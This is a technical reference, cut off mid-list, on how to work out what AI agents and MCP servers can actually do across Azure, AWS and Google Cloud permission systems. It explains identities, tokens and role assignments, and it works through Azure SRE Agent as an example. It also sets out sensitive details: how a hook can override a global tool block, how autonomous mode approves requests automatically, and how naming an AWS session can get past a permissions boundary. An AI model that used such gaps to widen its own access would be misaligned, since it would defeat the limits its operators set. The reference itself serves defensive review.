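# Effective permissions of AI agents and MCP servers: why a documented service identity does not show what a system can do

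## How an agent reaches a service, and which identity each step uses

The effective permissions of an AI agent are the operations that other computer systems will actually let it carry out, such as opening a particular file, changing a record or sending a message. Organisations that run agents usually record an identity for each one. A design document might state that the invoice assistant runs as an account named "invoice-reader". This gives the account's name and perhaps its intended use, but what the account can do depends on settings in the systems that hold the invoices. Those systems check their own settings, not the design document, whenever a request arrives. A request also tends to pass through several programs, and each may present a different identity to the next, so the last system may not check the identity that was recorded.

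### Agents, tools and servers

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that connects a model to other software and runs the two in a loop. When the model's output contains a request to run a function with particular arguments, the program runs it and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next output. A function that a model can call this way is a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox, queries a database or reads a file from storage.

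The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools to agents. In July 2026, the MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP's documented architecture, the host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host creates one MCP client for each server it connects to and handles the user's consent. The MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and it runs either as a process on the user's computer or as a remote service.

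An MCP server often holds no data itself. It translates a tool call into a request to another system, here called the downstream service, which holds the data and makes the final decision about access. The client-to-server leg connects the agent's application to the MCP server, and the server-to-service leg connects the MCP server to the downstream service. Much of the confusion about what agents can do comes from assuming that a fact about one leg also holds for the other.

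### Identities, credentials and roles

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what the requester may do. A system can authenticate an account correctly and still allow far too much, because the account may hold permissions that nobody meant to give it.

A principal is any user, service or agent that a system can recognise and grant permissions to. A service account is a principal that an administrator creates for a program. The program proves that it is entitled to use the account with a credential, such as a key, token or certificate, which somebody has to store and replace from time to time. With a managed identity, a term from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the cloud platform creates and rotates the credentials, so no secret is stored in a configuration file. This improves only authentication, and a managed identity can still hold permissions as broad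 as those of a service account with a password.

Many services accept access tokens, which are short-lived credentials issued by an authorization server. OAuth, the common standard for this, lets a user allow an application to act for her without giving it her password. An access token has an audience, which is the service it is meant for, and may carry OAuth scopes, which are labels such as "files:read" that limit what the token can be used for.

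The downstream service commonly stores its own permissions as role assignments. A role assignment consists of a principal, a role (a named set of operations) and the range of resources to which the role applies. In an example from Microsoft's documentation of agent identities, an agent receives the role "Storage Blob Data Contributor" on one storage account. The principal is the agent's identity, the role allows it to read and write stored files, and the range is the whole account. Azure also calls this range a "scope", which many readers of permission records confuse with the unrelated OAuth scopes.

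### The invoice request

Suppose an employee in a finance department types "read last month's invoices" into her company's chat application. The company runs a remote MCP server with a tool for reading invoices, which are stored as files in a cloud storage account. The server runs under a managed identity, listed in the design document as "invoice-reader".

| Step | Credential shown | Identity the receiver sees | Who decides |
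|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to chat application | Her company sign-in | The employee | The company's identity provider confirms who she is; the application admits her |
| Model to chat application | None | None | The application, which may ask her to confirm |
| MCP client to MCP server | Access token for the MCP server | The employee, through the chat application | The authorization server when it issues the token; the MCP server when it accepts it |
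| MCP server to storage service | A different access token, for storage | invoice-reader | The storage service, from its role assignments |

The model never holds a credential. It produces a tool call, and the application uses its credentials to carry out the call. The Model Context Protocol's tools documentation explains that a model can, by design, find and invoke tools automatically, so the employee need not have named the invoice tool or known that it existed.

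The client's first request to the MCP server typically carries no token. The server rejects it and points the client to a document that names the authorization server to use. The client opens a browser to that authorization server, the employee approves, and the authorization server sends back a code that the client exchanges for an access token. The client includes that token in every later request to the MCP server.

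On the server-to-service leg the MCP server starts again with a credential of its own. It obtains a storage token as invoice-reader, and the storage service checks that token and looks up the roles of invoice-reader. The employee appears nowhere in this exchange. If she has no right to open the invoices herself, the storage service cannot tell, and only a check in the MCP server's own code would stop her from reading them. (Other designs carry the user's identity through to the service.)

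Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, uses a different sequence. According to Microsoft, each agent identity belongs to a "blueprint", a directory object that governs a class of agents. Foundry first authenticates as the blueprint, using the project's managed identity as the credential. Microsoft's directory then issues a token for the agent identity. Foundry exchanges it for a token whose audience is the storage service and passes that token to the MCP server. The storage service checks the roles of the agent identity. A reviewer who read that the project "uses a managed identity" and looked up that identity's roles would therefore be examining the wrong principal. There may be exceptions, since Microsoft adds that some tool configurations still offer the managed identity as an authentication option.

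### What MCP's authorization rules cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorization optional, so a server need not check who is calling. For implementations that support authorization, the rules depend on the transport, the method by which client and server exchange messages. Those using HTTP should follow the specification's OAuth rules. Local servers commonly use STDIO, in which the server runs as a subprocess on the same machine and communicates through standard input and output. These servers should take credentials from the environment instead of following the OAuth rules. In standards documents, "should" allows exceptions, so an HTTP server that checks a custom key rather than using OAuth can still be an MCP server.

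The strictest OAuth rules tie a token to the server it is meant for. A client must name the MCP server it intends to call when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token, and the server must reject any token not meant for it. The server also must not forward the caller's token, which can lead to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a service trusts a request because of who relayed it. Foundry's arrangement is hard to reconcile with these rules because the token's audience is the storage service, not the MCP server.

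The MCP specification is less strict about scopes. When an MCP server refuses an unauthorized request, it should state which scopes are needed, and the client should request those. If the server states none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list, which is meant to be minimal. If a later operation needs more, the server should return an "insufficient scope" error, and the client can then request a new token that combines the scopes it requested before with the additional ones. A read-only token may therefore be replaced by one that also allows writing, and a record of the scopes first requested will not show the change.

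The storage service does not enforce any of these scopes. Suppose the employee's token carries only a scope for reading invoices, while invoice-reader holds the Contributor role from Microsoft's example. The storage service never receives her token, and it would accept a write from invoice-reader. Only the MCP server's own code prevents such a write, through the tools it offers and the checks it makes before acting.

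In the usual arrangement for local servers, the client starts the server as a subprocess with no explicit authentication between the two, and an API key in an environment variable may give the server access to the services behind it (Stack Overflow, 2026). The details vary by server. In November 2025 the developer who blogs as peteski22 (2025) examined three official MCP servers and found the same pattern in each. Grafana's server used a service-account token, GitHub's a personal access token and Stripe's a secret API key, all supplied at startup. Each running process therefore has one identity, whoever sends the request. If a colleague lends out a configuration file containing her personal GitHub token, GitHub will attribute the requests to her, not to the person typing. The blog post says developers chose this pattern because no standard existed for passing a user's identity to upstream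 services, security guidance forbids forwarding tokens, and building OAuth into every server is a lot of work. It covers three products at one date and may not describe their current options.

The protocol specifies little about which identity a server uses to call another service. The previous revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, dated 25 November 2025, states that a server calling other APIs "may act as an OAuth client to them", and that the token it uses there is a separate one issued by the other service's authorization server. This rules out reusing the caller's token, but leaves the implementer to decide which principal the server should use, which roles that principal should hold, and whether to pass along the user's identity. As a result, two servers that both follow the specification can give the same employee very different access to the same storage account.

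### The revision of 28 July 2026

The current specification came out on 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol post introducing its release candidate lists six changes to harden authorization. The one with the clearest security purpose addresses an attack on clients that use many authorization servers, in which a malicious server could trick the client into sending it a code that an honest server had issued. The client must now compare the issuer named in the reply with the issuer it recorded at the start. For now, authorization servers only "should" include the issuer, and if one neither includes it nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check.

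Two further changes concern client registration. A client may no longer reuse credentials from one authorization server at another, and during automatic registration it must declare its application type, so that authorization servers stop rejecting desktop programs by mistake. The remaining three changes clarify existing practice for locating a server's metadata, combining old and new scopes, and requesting refresh tokens. A refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without the user present, so an agent that holds one may keep its access long after the user has left. The release also deprecates automatic registration in favour of a metadata document that the client publishes at a web address.

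Outside the authorization chapter, MCP has also removed sessions, and each HTTP request now includes the method and tool names in its headers. A gateway between the client and server can therefore allow or refuse calls to individual tools. Requests also include the client's name and version, but these are not a credential because the client supplies them itself.

The revision did not change the basic division of labour. Authorization remains optional, and local servers still take credentials from their environment. Neither announcement lists any change to what a server does when it calls a downstream service. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an analysis for the Agentic AI Foundation, concludes that the six changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mostly spell out how established OAuth practice applies to MCP. Tabata's diagram of a typical deployment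 extends from the user to databases and internal services, but the changes concern only clients, MCP servers and the authorization servers that issue tokens for the client's access to the MCP server.

Enterprise-managed authorization is an optional extension with its own timetable, though it is sometimes presented as part of the July revision. *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (mcp.directory, 2026) dates its promotion to stable status to 18 June, nearly six weeks before that revision. Under the standard rules, every employee must approve each MCP server separately, which is tedious and leaves the security team without a common policy. According to Model Context Protocol, the extension has the company's identity provider decide who may reach which server, based on group membership, role and other access conditions. During single sign-on, the client receives a signed statement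 about the user from the identity provider, which it exchanges for an access token from the MCP server's authorization server. The employee sees no consent screen. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and early adopters include Anthropic's Claude applications and servers from Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

This gives a company better control over the connection between the client and the MCP server. An administrator can allow only the finance group to use the invoice server, and can see such access decisions in one place. But the exchange ends with a token for the MCP server. When that server calls the storage account, it still authenticates as invoice-reader, with whatever roles invoice-reader holds there.

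## What effective permission is, and why an identity does not establish it

An effective permission pairs an operation with a resource on which a downstream service would allow it. "Read the March invoices" and "delete the March invoices" are two such pairs. The effective permission of an agent or MCP server is the set of all such pairs it can obtain with any of its credentials.

Microsoft used the phrase "effective permissions" in July 2026, when it warned that an agent's combined access to several systems may be broader than reviewing each system separately would suggest. It gave no formula. The notation below is original to this reference and does not come from Microsoft or the MCP specification.

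### The definition in sets

Call the set of allowed pairs E. Let c be a credential that the component can use, and let A(c) be the set of pairs that downstream services allow when a request carries c. A(c) already takes account of every policy in the receiving service, including roles inherited from a wider range of resources and rules that deny access. If nothing restricts how the component uses its credentials, E contains everything that any of them allows:

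E = A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ … ∪ A(cₙ)

The symbol ∪ (union) combines sets. "Can use" covers more than the credentials named in a configuration file. It includes a key in an environment variable that the program can read, even if no current tool needs it, and any credential that the program can fetch from another system or borrow from a user.

Many MCP servers can act only through their tools, which may offer less than the downstream service would accept. Let T(c) be the set of pairs that the tools using c can express, meaning that some choice of arguments produces that request. Each A(c) then shrinks to its overlap with T(c), written with the symbol ∩:

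E = (A(c₁) ∩ T(c₁)) ∪ (A(c₂) ∩ T(c₂)) ∪ … ∪ (A(cₙ) ∩ T(cₙ))

Each credential's permissions have to be narrowed before they are combined. Suppose the invoice server gains a second credential, archive-writer, and a tool that uses it to save a file to any folder.

| Credential | What the storage service allows | What its tools can express | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-reader | Read invoices, write invoices | Read invoices | Read invoices |
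| archive-writer | Write to the archive | Write invoices, write to the archive | Write to the archive |

The server can read invoices and write to the archive. A reviewer who pooled all the credentials and all the tools before looking for the overlap would wrongly add "write invoices". The service would allow invoice-reader to write invoices, and archive-writer's tool can send a request to do so, but no single request combines that credential with that tool.

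Let D be the documented purpose, also written as pairs. Excess permission is E − D, the pairs that the component could carry out but its purpose does not include. Shortfall is D − E, the pairs that the purpose includes but the component cannot carry out. Suppose the design document calls for reading invoices, writing to the archive and reading the archive back. This server then has no excess and one shortfall, because it cannot read the archive. If a developer adds a tool that runs arbitrary commands with either credential, the limits in the third column no longer apply and "write invoices" becomes excess.

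E describes a single moment and lists operations one at a time. A reviewer could reasonably approve an agent's permission to read contracts and, separately, its permission to email outside addresses, but together these permissions let the agent send a contract to a stranger. Microsoft's July warning was about such cases, and comparing E with D pair by pair will not reveal them unless D also states which combinations are prohibited. E also omits anything the component causes by getting another principal to act.

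### Why the name of an account is not enough

A reviewer who reads "runs as invoice-reader" and concludes that the server can only read invoices has made an inference from an identity to a permission. The case against that inference has four premises:

1. Authentication settles only who is asking.
2. The service that guards a resource keeps its own record of who may do what.
3. That record can change while the identity stays the same.
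4. The identity in the documentation may not be the one that makes the request.

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud systems, is a good test of all four. In November 2026 it gained connections to Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft writes in the announcement, collected on its *azure sre agent* blog page, that trust determines which identity can authenticate, while each cloud's access management determines what that identity can access. Choosing "Write" for the Google connection gives the agent no additional permissions in Google Cloud.

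Some credentials do not fully separate authentication from permission. Microsoft's guidance on monitoring data warns that a storage account key lets its holder read, write, create and delete files throughout the account. An administrator can also generate a shared access signature, a credential with particular permissions, such as read-only access, built into it. Each of these credentials both lets its holder in and determines what the holder may do. This weakens the claim about authentication, but it still does not justify inferring permissions from an identity. When the service receives a storage key, it does not check any account's roles, so the name of the account the program runs under reveals even less about what the program can do.

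In Azure, the service that guards a resource keeps the record of permissions. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* describes role-based access control as the primary security boundary on what the agent can do. But an agent's permissions may be recorded in more than one place. Each connection to Amazon's cloud uses the role and permissions configured in the Amazon account it reaches, and the agent's identity needs roles in every Google Cloud project it is to investigate. A single Azure identity can therefore have permissions in three companies' systems, and a reviewer who checked only Azure's list would miss those in Amazon's and Google's.

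An agent's permissions can change while its identity stays the same. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, administrators can adjust the roles of the agent's managed identity at any time, and adding a resource group to the agent's range automatically assigns roles on that group. Microsoft can also change what a role contains. *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* lists updated permissions for several roles in both May and June 2026, but the list does not show whether any particular agent gained or lost access. The July post describes a slower change, in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants wider access than intended without rethinking the role. Microsoft calls this pattern common but gives no figures.

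The acting identity can differ from the documented one for some of the agent's work, but not for all of it. According to Microsoft, Azure creates two managed identities with each agent. The operator manages one, the "user-assigned" identity, and the other is for internal operations. Ordinary requests to Azure resources use the user-assigned identity, so the documentation names the right principal for those. But the GitHub connection uses the account of whoever signed in to set it up. The Outlook and Teams connections also hold a user's sign-in, and the agent uses the managed identity only to reach the connector that stores it. For connections to MCP servers, Microsoft's table of identities lists only "Varies". Requests to Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets, use the internal identity unless someone specifies the user-assigned one.

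Another variant, which appeared at the same November conference, lets developers start a short Azure SRE Agent session inside the Azure Container Apps portal. That session runs under the developer's own identity, so two components with the same product name can have access to quite different resources.

The points about authentication and record-keeping are enough on their own to show that permissions can't be inferred from a name. Permissions can also change, so even a correct reading of the record can go out of date. And the system may use a different account from the documented one, in which case a correct and current reading would be of the wrong account.

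### Default roles and documented roles

Some identities are more informative than "invoice-reader". When a product creates a dedicated identity for one purpose, it may assign the same roles every time, so a reviewer who recognises the identity can predict its permissions. Published defaults are therefore useful evidence, but they describe the identity at creation and can depend on how the operator set up the product. Azure SRE Agent's setup, for example, lets an operator choose individual resource groups, but Microsoft also describes a version in which the operator picks whole subscriptions and grants the agent read access to them. The identity looks the same afterwards in both cases.

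Documentation may also list the role assignments themselves, which gives a reviewer much more evidence, but the names of roles still need their definitions. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* explains that Owner, which sounds like the most powerful role in Azure, carries none of the "data actions" for Azure SRE Agent. (Azure distinguishes actions that manage a resource, such as changing its settings, from data actions, which work with what is inside it.) A subscription's Owner whose only role on the agent is Author cannot chat with it, while a colleague with the Standard User role can. A dated list of assignments that covers every credential and includes the definition of each role would be strong evidence of effective permission, and the identity would serve only to show whose assignments to read.

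A role's absence from a design document also does not show that the account lacks the role, because the service checks its own record. Nor does it show that the role is excess if a reviewer finds it. Excess depends on the component's purpose, which may require the role. The role may even add nothing to E. Azure's Monitoring Contributor role includes everything in its Monitoring Reader role, so an account that holds both on the same resources can do no more than with Monitoring Contributor alone.

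### Azure SRE Agent at the "Reader" level

Azure groups resources, such as databases and running applications, into resource groups, and resource groups into subscriptions. An operator who creates an Azure SRE Agent chooses the resource groups it will look after and one of two permission levels, "Reader" or "Privileged". Microsoft describes Reader as read-only access to the assigned resource groups, and says the agent can make repairs only by temporarily using a user's permissions after explicit approval. The agent's roles can be compared with this documented purpose.

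At both levels, Microsoft's permissions documentation lists four roles as "always assigned" to the agent's managed identity. Three (Reader, Log Analytics Reader and Monitoring Reader) apply to the chosen resource groups and match the description. The fourth, Monitoring Contributor, applies to the whole subscription. Microsoft says the agent needs this role to acknowledge and close alerts.

Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Monitor* lists the permissions in Monitoring Contributor, which allow considerably more than closing alerts. The first is a wildcard, `*/read`, described as reading resources of all types except secrets. Since a role on a subscription applies to the resource groups inside it, the agent's identity may view the settings of resources in groups that the operator never chose. It may also run log searches across the subscription. Microsoft's instructions for managing the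 agent present subscription-wide Reader access as an optional extra "for broader access", but Monitoring Contributor already lets the identity view resources and their properties across the subscription.

An agent can learn a good deal by reading settings and logs. In an example from Microsoft's *Diagnose with Azure observability in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent reads an application's console logs and finds a supplier's rate limit among the application's environment settings. But the Monitoring Contributor role has no data actions, so it does not let the agent open stored files. Microsoft's guidance on monitoring roles adds that the role gives no access to logs that an administrator has sent to a storage account or an event hub (a service for streaming data).

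The role's wildcards also let the agent create, edit and delete alert rules, and manage the components that collect data about applications. The role lets it retrieve the shared keys that machines use to connect to a log workspace. Under the definition of E, a key that the agent can retrieve is another credential it can use, so whatever the key allows belongs in the union. The role does not let the agent modify resources outside monitoring, for example by restarting an application or resizing a database.

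How much of this is excess depends on how a reviewer writes down the purpose:

| What the managed identity may do | Where | If the purpose is read-only access to the chosen groups | If the purpose also includes acknowledging and closing the subscription's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| View resources and search logs | Chosen resource groups | Within purpose | Within purpose |
| View resources and search logs | Rest of the subscription | Excess | Excess |
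| Acknowledge and close alerts | Whole subscription | Excess | Within purpose |
| Create, edit and delete alert rules | Whole subscription | Excess | Excess |
| Retrieve the shared keys of log workspaces | Whole subscription | Excess | Excess |

Microsoft's table of roles also mentions updating monitoring settings, so a reader could argue that the agent's purpose is wider still and covers alert rules. It would then be hard to keep describing the agent as read-only.

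The table shows the access that the roles allow. The agent's tools, as Microsoft describes them, do not narrow that access much. The agent can search for resources across subscriptions, run Azure's command-line read commands for any service, and run write commands with approval. Administrators can add rules that block particular tools or commands, but according to Microsoft's documentation, a hook (a custom check that an administrator writes) can override even a global block. A rule can also make the agent ask first, but in autonomous mode the agent approves such requests automatically.

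Blocking tools by name can also leave an agent with less access than it needs. A Microsoft blog post describes an agent that has to fetch billing data for a report on cloud spending. The request changes nothing, but it uses a web method normally associated with sending data, so the agent runs it through its tool for write commands. An administrator who blocked that tool to keep the agent read-only would also block the spending report.

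### Borrowed credentials

According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, when an agent tries a command that its managed identity lacks permission to run, Azure refuses it. The agent then reports the refusal and asks for permission to run the command again with the user's credentials. If an administrator clicks "Grant permissions", Azure evaluates the second attempt against the administrator's roles. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work or school account can grant this permission.

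Once an administrator agrees, E includes operations that no list of the managed identity's roles would show, and which operations these are depends on who agreed. The person who creates an agent automatically becomes an SRE Agent Administrator, and assigning resource groups to the agent requires the Owner or User Access Administrator role on those groups. The administrator who agrees will therefore often have far more access than the Reader level suggests. This is not necessarily excess, since Microsoft documents the arrangement and a person has to approve it. But a reviewer who wants to know the most that a Reader-level agent could do also has to look up the administrators' roles.

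Microsoft's descriptions differ on how long the agent can use a user's permissions. Its main documentation, as of early June 2026, states that the agent does not retain those permissions and returns to its managed identity after the operation. The product's own site, in a version from the same week, states that the system encrypts the administrator's token and stores it with the record of the approval. In a "deep investigation", the agent reuses the token for every operation within that task, but not for other tasks. Both accounts agree that the agent eventually returns to its own identity. Until Microsoft clarifies this, a cautious reviewer should assume that one approval can cover a whole investigation.

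### An agent with no resource groups

*Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* also states that if an operator assigns no resource groups when creating an agent, the managed identity "has no permissions". Taken literally, this conflicts with the list of roles that are "always assigned", because one of them, Monitoring Contributor, applies to the subscription and does not depend on any resource group.

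Microsoft's documentation of the agent's diagnostic features mostly resolves the conflict. According to that documentation, the agent receives Monitoring Contributor when the operator either configures resource groups during creation or connects Azure Monitor, Azure's monitoring service, as the source of incidents. An agent created with no resource groups can therefore start with no permissions, so "always" is too strong. But if the operator connected Azure Monitor a month later, the agent could then read settings throughout the subscription, still with no resource groups and under the same identity. Someone who had read only the sentence about having no permissions would have no reason to expect this.

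A similar doubt applies to Microsoft's statement that removing a resource group from the agent "revokes all access to it". Removal may well delete the roles on that group, but the subscription-wide Monitoring Contributor role would still let the identity read the group's settings unless removal deleted that assignment too, which the documentation does not mention. Only the subscription's current list of role assignments can show which of these descriptions fits a particular agent.

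Microsoft suggests a different check, asking the agent "What Azure resources can you see?" and confirming that the answer includes the resource groups the operator configured. This can reveal missing access, such as a resource group the agent cannot reach. It is a poor test for excess access, because the agent may not mention everything its identity could read, and the question does not cover what that identity could change.

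## How role assignments and policies combine in the service that decides

A current list of role assignments shows what administrators have granted, but the service that receives a request may combine those grants with limits and prohibitions that other people have set elsewhere. Each cloud does this differently. In Amazon's cloud, attaching another policy to an account can remove access, while in Azure assigning another role never does. A reviewer who knows only one of these clouds can have every record and still misjudge what access an account has.

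### Grants, limits and denials in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps permissions in policies, documents whose statements allow or deny particular operations on particular resources. A program on AWS commonly acts through a role, a principal it takes on for a limited time. Each time it takes on a role, it opens a session and receives temporary credentials for that session. Six kinds of policy can affect what the session may do.

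| Policy | What it applies to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | The role | Grants operations to the role |
| Resource-based policy | One resource, such as a storage bucket | Grants named principals access to that resource |
| Permissions boundary | The role | Limits what the role's own policies can grant |
| Session policy | One session, from the moment it opens | Limits that session |
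| Service control policy | Accounts in an organization | Limits every principal in those accounts |
| Resource control policy | Accounts in an organization | Limits access to the resources in those accounts |

Any of these can also contain an explicit deny, a statement that forbids an operation outright. AWS (2025) gives the order of its checks for a request within a single account, in a draft edition of its documentation for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud:

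1. AWS searches every applicable policy for an explicit deny. If it finds one, it refuses the request.
2. The organization's resource control policies and service control policies, if there are any, must each allow the operation.
3. AWS checks the resource-based policy. A grant here can sometimes settle the matter at once.
4. Otherwise, an identity-based policy must allow the operation.
5. If the role has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow it too.
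6. If the program passed a session policy when it opened the session, that policy must also allow it.

If a policy does not mention an operation, AWS calls the result an implicit deny. An explicit deny overrides every grant, but certain grants in resource-based policies can allow an operation despite an implicit deny.

Boundaries and session policies do not grant permissions themselves. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user's boundary allows every action in three services, for storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only other policy allows her to create user accounts. She cannot do anything, because no action is allowed by both.

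The same policy can therefore have opposite effects depending on how it is applied. For example, the AWS managed policy ReadOnlyAccess adds read permissions when it is attached to a role, but removes all other permissions when it is passed as a session policy. The statement "the agent has ReadOnlyAccess" in a design document may describe either arrangement. If the policy is attached to the role, the agent may also be able to write, because the role can have other policies.

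According to AWS, service control policies affect only the organization's member accounts, so they do not restrict an agent that runs in the management account. Resource control policies always include a default statement that allows everything and that no administrator can detach, so they narrow access only through explicit denies.

### A session with one permission left

Suppose the invoice agent runs on AWS under a role called invoice-agent, and the invoices are in a storage bucket. The role's own policy allows Get (read a file), List (see which files exist), Put (write a file) and Delete. The security team has set a boundary that allows Get, List and Put. The agent's code opens a session with a session policy that allows Get and Delete.

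| Operation | Role's policy | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| List | Allows | Allows | Does not mention it | Refused |
| Put | Allows | Allows | Does not mention it | Refused |
| Delete | Allows | Does not mention it | Allows | Refused |

The agent can perform only Get, the one operation that both the role's policy and the session policy allow. A reviewer who read only the role's policy would expect four operations, while one who read only the session policy would expect two and would wrongly report that the agent can delete invoices.

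This result applies to one session, and the agent may be able to open others. AWS's guidance on agents describes code on Bedrock AgentCore, its hosting platform for agents, that starts with an "execution role" and opens a narrower session for each tool by passing a session policy. This restricts each tool, but if the same program could be made to open a session as invoice-agent without a session policy, the component could use the resulting credential, and that credential's permissions would belong in E. The agent's effective permissions would then be Get, List and Put, because the boundary applies to every session of the role. The execution role's own permissions also belong in E.

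Developers who use a ready-made coding assistant usually cannot add a session policy, because they do not control the code that makes the requests. The agent acts with whatever role they select in a configuration file. A boundary on that role restricts the agent, but it restricts developers just as much if they use the same role for their own work.

### Exceptions that resource policies create

Now suppose that the bucket's own policy grants Delete to the invoice agent. Whether the grant works depends on how it identifies the agent.

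If the bucket policy names the role, the boundary and the session policy still apply, and AWS refuses the request because the boundary does not list Delete. But the principal that makes the request is strictly the session, whose identifier combines the role's name with a session name. If the bucket policy names that session, AWS treats the permission as granted to it directly, and an implicit deny in the role's policy, the boundary or the session policy no longer blocks the request. The agent can then delete invoices even though its boundary does not list Delete. The program that opens a session chooses the session's name, so another program with access to the role might get the same permission by choosing the same name.

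The exception also applies, less obviously, when a bucket policy names everyone as the principal but adds a condition that restricts the grant to requests from invoice-agent. According to AWS, boundaries and session policies do not limit a grant written this way, even though it looks equivalent to naming the role.

For a session within one account, the rules can be put in the notation used for E:

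A(c) = ([(I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S] ∪ N) ∩ O − X

I is what the role's own policies allow, and R is what resource-based policies grant to the role by name. B and S are what the boundary and the session policy allow, and each contains everything if no such policy exists. N is what resource-based policies grant to the session directly or through the open-principal form. O is what the organization's policies allow, and X is everything that an explicit deny forbids. In the invoice case, R and N were empty, and the result was Get. With Delete in N, the result is Get and Delete. If the security team added an explicit deny for Delete to the boundary, Delete would be in X, and the result would be Get again.

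A reviewer who reads only the role's policies can also miss permissions. If the role's policy neither allowed nor denied Get but the bucket policy granted it to the role, the agent could still read the invoices, because the formula joins I and R before applying the limits.

AWS gives an example in which the exception exposes a credential. A user called Nikhil has a boundary that does not mention Secrets Manager, the AWS service for storing passwords and keys. If a secret's own policy lets him read it, he can retrieve and decrypt it despite the boundary. The same boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, so he cannot access that bucket even if its policy grants him access. An agent in Nikhil's position could do more than read the secret, because it could use a password stored there as another credential.

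The formula does not cover every service. A role's trust policy, which determines who may take on the role, and an encryption key's policy must each explicitly allow the principal; a grant in the caller's own policy is not enough. Requests from one AWS account to another follow a separate procedure.

### Azure's assignments add up

Azure has no everyday equivalent of the permissions boundary. Microsoft describes its role system as additive, so a principal's effective permissions are the sum of its role assignments. In Microsoft's example, giving a user the Reader role on one resource group has no effect because the user already has the broad Contributor role on the whole subscription.

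An agent with the Contributor role on a subscription can change everything that role allows in every resource group there, even if an administrator tries to restrict the agent by giving it the Reader role on a sensitive group. The Reader assignment will appear in that group's list of roles and look like a restriction. To restrict the agent, the administrator has to remove the Contributor assignment or replace it with a narrower one.

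An agent can also get roles from assignments made in places that a reviewer might not check. Permissions granted at a higher level apply to everything below it. Microsoft's *What is Azure RBAC?* gives the example of a group that has the Contributor role on a subscription, and therefore on every resource in it. Group membership is transitive, so if the agent's identity belongs to a group that belongs to a second group, the agent receives the second group's roles.

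Suppose invoice-reader has one direct assignment, a role that reads files in the invoice storage account. Somebody has also added it to a group called finance-automation, which holds Storage Blob Data Contributor on the whole subscription. The agent can now write to files in every storage account in the subscription, including the invoice account. This access comes from an assignment recorded on the subscription under the group's name, so it doesn't appear among the agent's direct assignments or those made on the invoice account.

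A reviewer has to work out the sum separately for management operations and data operations. A request to change a storage account's settings goes to Azure Resource Manager, which handles management requests, while a request to read a file goes to the storage service. Both services look up the caller's role assignments, but they check for different kinds of permission. Storage Blob Data Contributor gives the agent in the example access to the contents of files, and a reviewer who looked only for powerful management roles such as Owner and Contributor would miss it. Checking only for data permissions would also be insufficient, because Monitoring Contributor has none but still lets its holder retrieve keys.

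Azure has one kind of record that takes access away, the deny assignment. It blocks particular operations even when a role assignment allows them, as Philip (2022) explained in an answer on Microsoft's question forum (*azure RBAC*). So a role assignment proves that somebody granted access, but a reviewer who wants to show that the agent can use it must also check for deny assignments.

### Inherited policies and boundaries in Google Cloud

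Google Cloud arranges resources in projects, projects in folders, and folders under an organization. Allow policies grant permissions by giving roles to principals. A resource is subject to its own allow policy and those of its project, folder and organization, as Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* explains. Up to this point the system resembles Azure's: a role granted at a higher level also applies at lower levels, and a narrower role granted lower down does not reduce it.

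Google Cloud also lets administrators attach deny policies to a project, a folder or the organization. Google Cloud's *IAM policy types* states that everything below that level inherits them and that a single resource can have up to 500 attached. A principal access boundary sets which resources a principal is eligible to reach, whatever roles the principal holds there. According to a 2025 version of *IAM policy types*, Google Cloud evaluates these boundaries first, then deny policies and finally allow policies.

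Here the invoice agent might have four relevant records:

- The project that holds the invoices gives it a role for reading files.
- The finance folder above the project gives it a role for reading, writing and deleting files.
- A deny policy on the organization forbids it to delete files.
- A principal access boundary limits it to resources in the finance folder.

The agent can read and write files throughout the finance folder, but the deny policy prevents it from deleting them. A reviewer who looked only at the project would have concluded that the agent could only read files. If somebody in the sales department later grants the agent a role on a sales project, that role will have no effect while the boundary is in place.

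The boundary is easy to overlook because administrators attach it to sets of principals, not to resources. Someone who collected every allow and deny policy on the bucket, the project, the folder and the organization would still miss it, and in this example would think the agent more powerful than it is. Google Cloud's *Policy types* now lists a fourth type, the access policy, which was not in the 2025 version, so a checklist written that year would omit it. One documented use of access policies is to deny access to resources in Eventarc, Google's service for passing events between applications.

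Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management* explains that anyone who calls a tool on one of Google's own remote MCP servers needs the Tool User role on the project as well as the usual roles for the service behind the tool. An agent using such a server can therefore do only what both sets of roles allow. A principal with broad storage roles but no Tool User role cannot use them through the MCP server, although it may still be able to call the storage service directly. A principal with only the Tool User role can call the tool but will get nothing from the storage service.

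Administrators can attach conditions to these grants, such as a time of day, a type of resource or a tag. An assignment in the list may therefore allow nothing when a reviewer tests it and a great deal an hour later. Conditions can also apply to deny policies and boundaries, which then restrict access only while the condition holds.

### How AWS marks requests from its MCP servers

Conditions can also depend on the route a request took. AWS hosts several MCP servers, four of which it launched in preview at its re:Invent conference in 2025. These servers forward each request with the caller's own credentials. If a developer's agent uses one to delete a file, the request reaches the storage service under the developer's role, just as it would if she had typed the command herself.

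To separate the two cases, AWS adds two context keys to the forwarded request. A context key is a piece of information about a request that the conditions in a policy can test. As AWS defines them:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is "true" if the request came through any MCP server that AWS manages.
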